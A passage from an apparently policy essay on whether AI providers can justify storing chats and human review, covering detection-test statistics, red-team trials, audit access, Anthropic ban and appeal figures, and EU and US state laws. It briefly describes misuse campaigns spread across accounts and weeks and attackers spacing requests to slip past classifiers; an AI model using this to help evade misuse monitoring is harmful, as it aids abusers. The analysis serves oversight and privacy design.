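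| 7-day provider store | 10 | 0 to 20 | Yes, except at the extreme | Unclear |
| 30-day customer-held logs | 3 | –7 to 13 | Unclear | Unclear |

Both answers about customer-held logs can now reverse. If the provider store really finds 80 campaigns and the logs find 87, the provider store fails even the stricter test. If the true numbers are 90 and 77, switching to the logs loses 13 campaigns, and the provider store passes even the more lenient test. The only firm result is that relying on screening alone loses at least 20 campaigns.

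An error of five percentage points is also optimistic. If a provider's system finds 85 of 100 test campaigns, the usual 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. Reducing it to five takes about 200 campaigns.

The provider can learn more from the same number of campaigns by running both systems on each one. Suppose both find 80 of the 100, only the provider store finds another five, only the customer-held logs find another two, and neither finds the remaining 13. The totals are still 85 and 82, but the difference now depends on just seven campaigns. If *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one system finds, and *n* is the number of campaigns, the margin of error on the difference, as a share of all campaigns, is roughly

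1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With *b* = 5, *c* = 2 and *n* = 100, the margin is about five percentage points, so using the logs could mean detecting anywhere from eight fewer campaigns to two more. Two separate tests of 100 campaigns each would give a margin of about ten points.

Whether this evidence is enough depends on how sure the provider must be. The chance that the provider store really finds more is roughly 85%, and the chance that the logs lose no more than five in every 100 campaigns is a little under 80%. The graded standard requires storage to be justified on a "more likely than not" basis, so both original answers stand for now. If the standard required 95% certainty, the test would establish neither. Confirming both at that level would take about 660 campaigns with the same proportions, which would narrow the estimated loss to between one and five in every 100.

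Some lawyers and officials interviewed by Janjeva and colleagues worried that numbers would give decision-makers "false confidence", particularly in cases near the middle. The example supports them, because 85 against 82 looks like a real difference until someone calculates the margin of error. But leaving out the numbers would not remove the uncertainty. A provider that wrote only that its own storage is "more effective" would hide both the three-campaign difference and the margin of error.

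### When the harm has never happened

Most providers will never have hundreds of real misuse campaigns to study, and they may have none involving the worst harms. Nobody can count how many chatbot-assisted pandemics have been prevented by storing data for 30 days. A provider could therefore object that a standard based on past cases would forbid precautions against the most serious disasters.

The objection is right that a clean record proves little. Three years without an attack can't rule out an average rate of one a year, because if attacks happen at random at that rate, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with current data.

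But precaution on its own can justify almost anything. Suppose a biological attack would kill 100,000 people, and storage would raise the chance of stopping it from 55% to 85%. Storage would then save an average of 300 lives a year if the annual chance of an attempt is one in 100, but only 0.03 if it is one in a million. No one knows which is closer to the truth, so a provider that wants to store everything can choose a probability that justifies doing so.

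A red-team trial avoids part of this problem. In such a trial, people hired to attack a system test its defences. They can't show how often real attacks happen, but they can show whether the monitoring would notice one. A useful trial of storage might work like this:

1. An outside team designs a campaign that uses a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen and spreads its requests over several accounts and three weeks.
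2. The team carries it out on the live service without telling the staff who handle flags.
3. The provider keeps the team's conversations and runs each monitoring system on them, with 7 days of history, with 30 days, and with screening alone.
4. The outside team records which systems found the campaign, and whether they did so before the stand-in would have been ready.

The red team wrote these conversations, so keeping them doesn't intrude on any customer. The provider can test a 60-day or 90-day window without storing anyone else's chats for that long. AI agents could also run many variations cheaply, which would help the provider reach the hundreds of campaigns required for a precise comparison.

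The results depend on how well the team imitates real attackers. Paid testers may be less patient than a state agency, or may know too much about the classifiers. A provider could also choose campaigns that favour long storage, for example by making each one last exactly 25 days. Outsiders should choose the timing, ideally based on what victims and police know about real attacks. The trial measures only how much misuse the systems catch, so the provider still needs ordinary traffic to measure false positives.

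A provider that relies on a forecast of harm instead of a record of it should be allowed to act before it has proof, but only for a short time. The European code already does something similar by requiring companies to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and to list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For storage, a provider could state in writing that it will delete conversations after seven days unless red-team trials within six months show that the longer storage period finds more misuse.

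### When attackers can read the evidence

Publishing detection figures could help misusers avoid detection. If a provider announces that its software misses nearly all campaigns that make fewer than one suspicious request a week, attackers will space out their requests. Security teams have good reason to keep such details secret.

Providers don't have the same reason to keep everything secret, because attackers gain little from knowing how many innocent people's chats a provider's staff opened last year.

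| Safe to publish | For an auditor or regulator |
|---|---|
| How many conversations the provider stores, and for how long | Detection rates for each method of attack |
| How many chats people opened, and the share that were real misuse | The scores that trigger a flag |
| Bans, appeals and reversals, by reason | How long each type of campaign went unnoticed |
| Police reports, and what is known of their outcomes | Red-team methods that succeeded |

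An auditor needs access to the confidential half to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. When assessors get more access, the companies can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. An auditor limited to public information and products could not verify any of the detection figures in the worked test.

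Illinois has legislated for something closer to a confidential audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor would see unredacted documents, but the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and copy nothing. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

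The company would still choose and pay the auditor and decide what to redact, though it would have to describe and justify the redactions. An auditor who wants to be hired again may be reluctant to conclude that a profitable product stores too much data. For the most intrusive levels, a regulator or an independent panel could choose the auditor instead.

Secrecy can also have a time limit. The European code protects outside evaluators who follow a company's disclosure procedure, which may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Detection data may need to stay secret for longer, because a provider can't always fix a weakness in that time. But once a provider has replaced a classifier, it could publish the old one's failures, because they are then much less useful to attackers.

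A privacy audit should not create another group of people who read private chats. Auditors can check most of the standard from access logs, deletion records, red-team conversations and totals. If they need real flagged chats to judge the reviewers' accuracy, they should read a small random sample with names removed.

### What outsiders can check now

#### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. The figures below come from its transparency pages, beginning with *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 are taken from the *Public Data* page of No AI Lockout, a campaign site that repeats Anthropic's figures.

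| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic's page doesn't explain either change. The company may have started banning mass sign-ups automatically and caught more honest users among them, or it may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The published figures fit both explanations, so they can't show whether the rise in reversals is a reason for concern or for some confidence.

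Anthropic's ban totals don't show how much misuse it catches, because it also bans people for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported location (*Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*). *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) described the totals as covering only breaches of the usage policy, while the January 2026 edition added breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. If the count broadened along with the description, the earlier and later totals are not comparable.

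About 3.5% of bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. If the people who didn't appeal had been just as likely to succeed, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistaken bans, not just the 42,000 it reversed. The true number is probably far below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Anthropic's page gives no recall or precision for its classifiers, and no count of the chats its staff opened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, lists classifiers, human review and investigations among its tools but gives no detection rates either. The missing figures matter more for influence operations, where OpenAI considers monitoring after release potentially more useful than testing beforehand, because monitoring may be the main safeguard. On the public record, neither company has met the proposed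 standard for storage or human review.

#### Duties to monitor

The new laws below require AI companies to disclose more about safety, but none clearly requires them to compare their monitoring with a less intrusive method.

| Rules | What they require | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Monitoring after release, by methods the company largely chooses | The EU's AI Office, from unredacted reports |
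| California, since January 2026 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | State officials, with no routine audit |
| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety protocols and incident reports | State officials, with no required audit |
| Illinois, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Broadly the same as California | An independent auditor every year |
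| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Assessing and reducing risks to society | An independent auditor every year |

The European code comes closest to imposing a duty to monitor. Signatories must gather information about how their models behave after release. The code's examples include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, information about breaches of the company's rules, and "privacy-preserving logging". It lists filtering prompts and outputs separately, as an example of a safeguard. The code therefore doesn't require a company to keep every conversation for 30 days.

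It could make a more modest argument from the code's preamble, which warns that information about an incident may be lost before the company learns of it. This supports keeping some records in advance. The code also tells companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't extend to everyone's chats, and the GDPR still applies.

The code's principle of proportionality requires a company's scrutiny to increase with the danger from the model. Unlike the legal test used here, it doesn't address whether that scrutiny intrudes too much on users.

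Still, the reports companies send to the AI Office could help an assessor with access to them. These reports must describe every safety measure and its limitations, and companies must generally update them at least every six months for their most capable models. Incident reports must include the causes and any safeguards that failed, which would reveal some of the misuse that monitoring missed. It is less certain whether the AI Office can examine all this. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

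The American state laws cover only very large harms. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as presented on AGORA, describes a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below the casualty threshold. These laws therefore largely do not cover monitoring for fraud or for threats by one person.

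California's SB 53 does not expressly require companies to monitor conversations. They must report the critical incidents they discover, but de Mello Barreto warns that such a duty may discourage them from looking. The law forbids materially false statements about how a company follows its own framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials have no systematic way to check these statements and would have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

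New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compare the laws' starting dates and requirements. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

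ChatGPT will face a European audit sooner. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Besides the annual audit, OpenAI will have to give approved researchers access to some data, according to Search Engine Journal. The designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, so it isn't clear how closely the auditor will examine the monitoring of private chats.

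The Illinois audits could cover that monitoring if providers wanted them to. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a vague framework will be easy to comply with. But a provider could write into its framework that it will store conversations for 30 days only while trials show that seven days would miss serious attacks. From 2028, an outside auditor with access to the trial results would have to check every year whether the provider had kept that promise.
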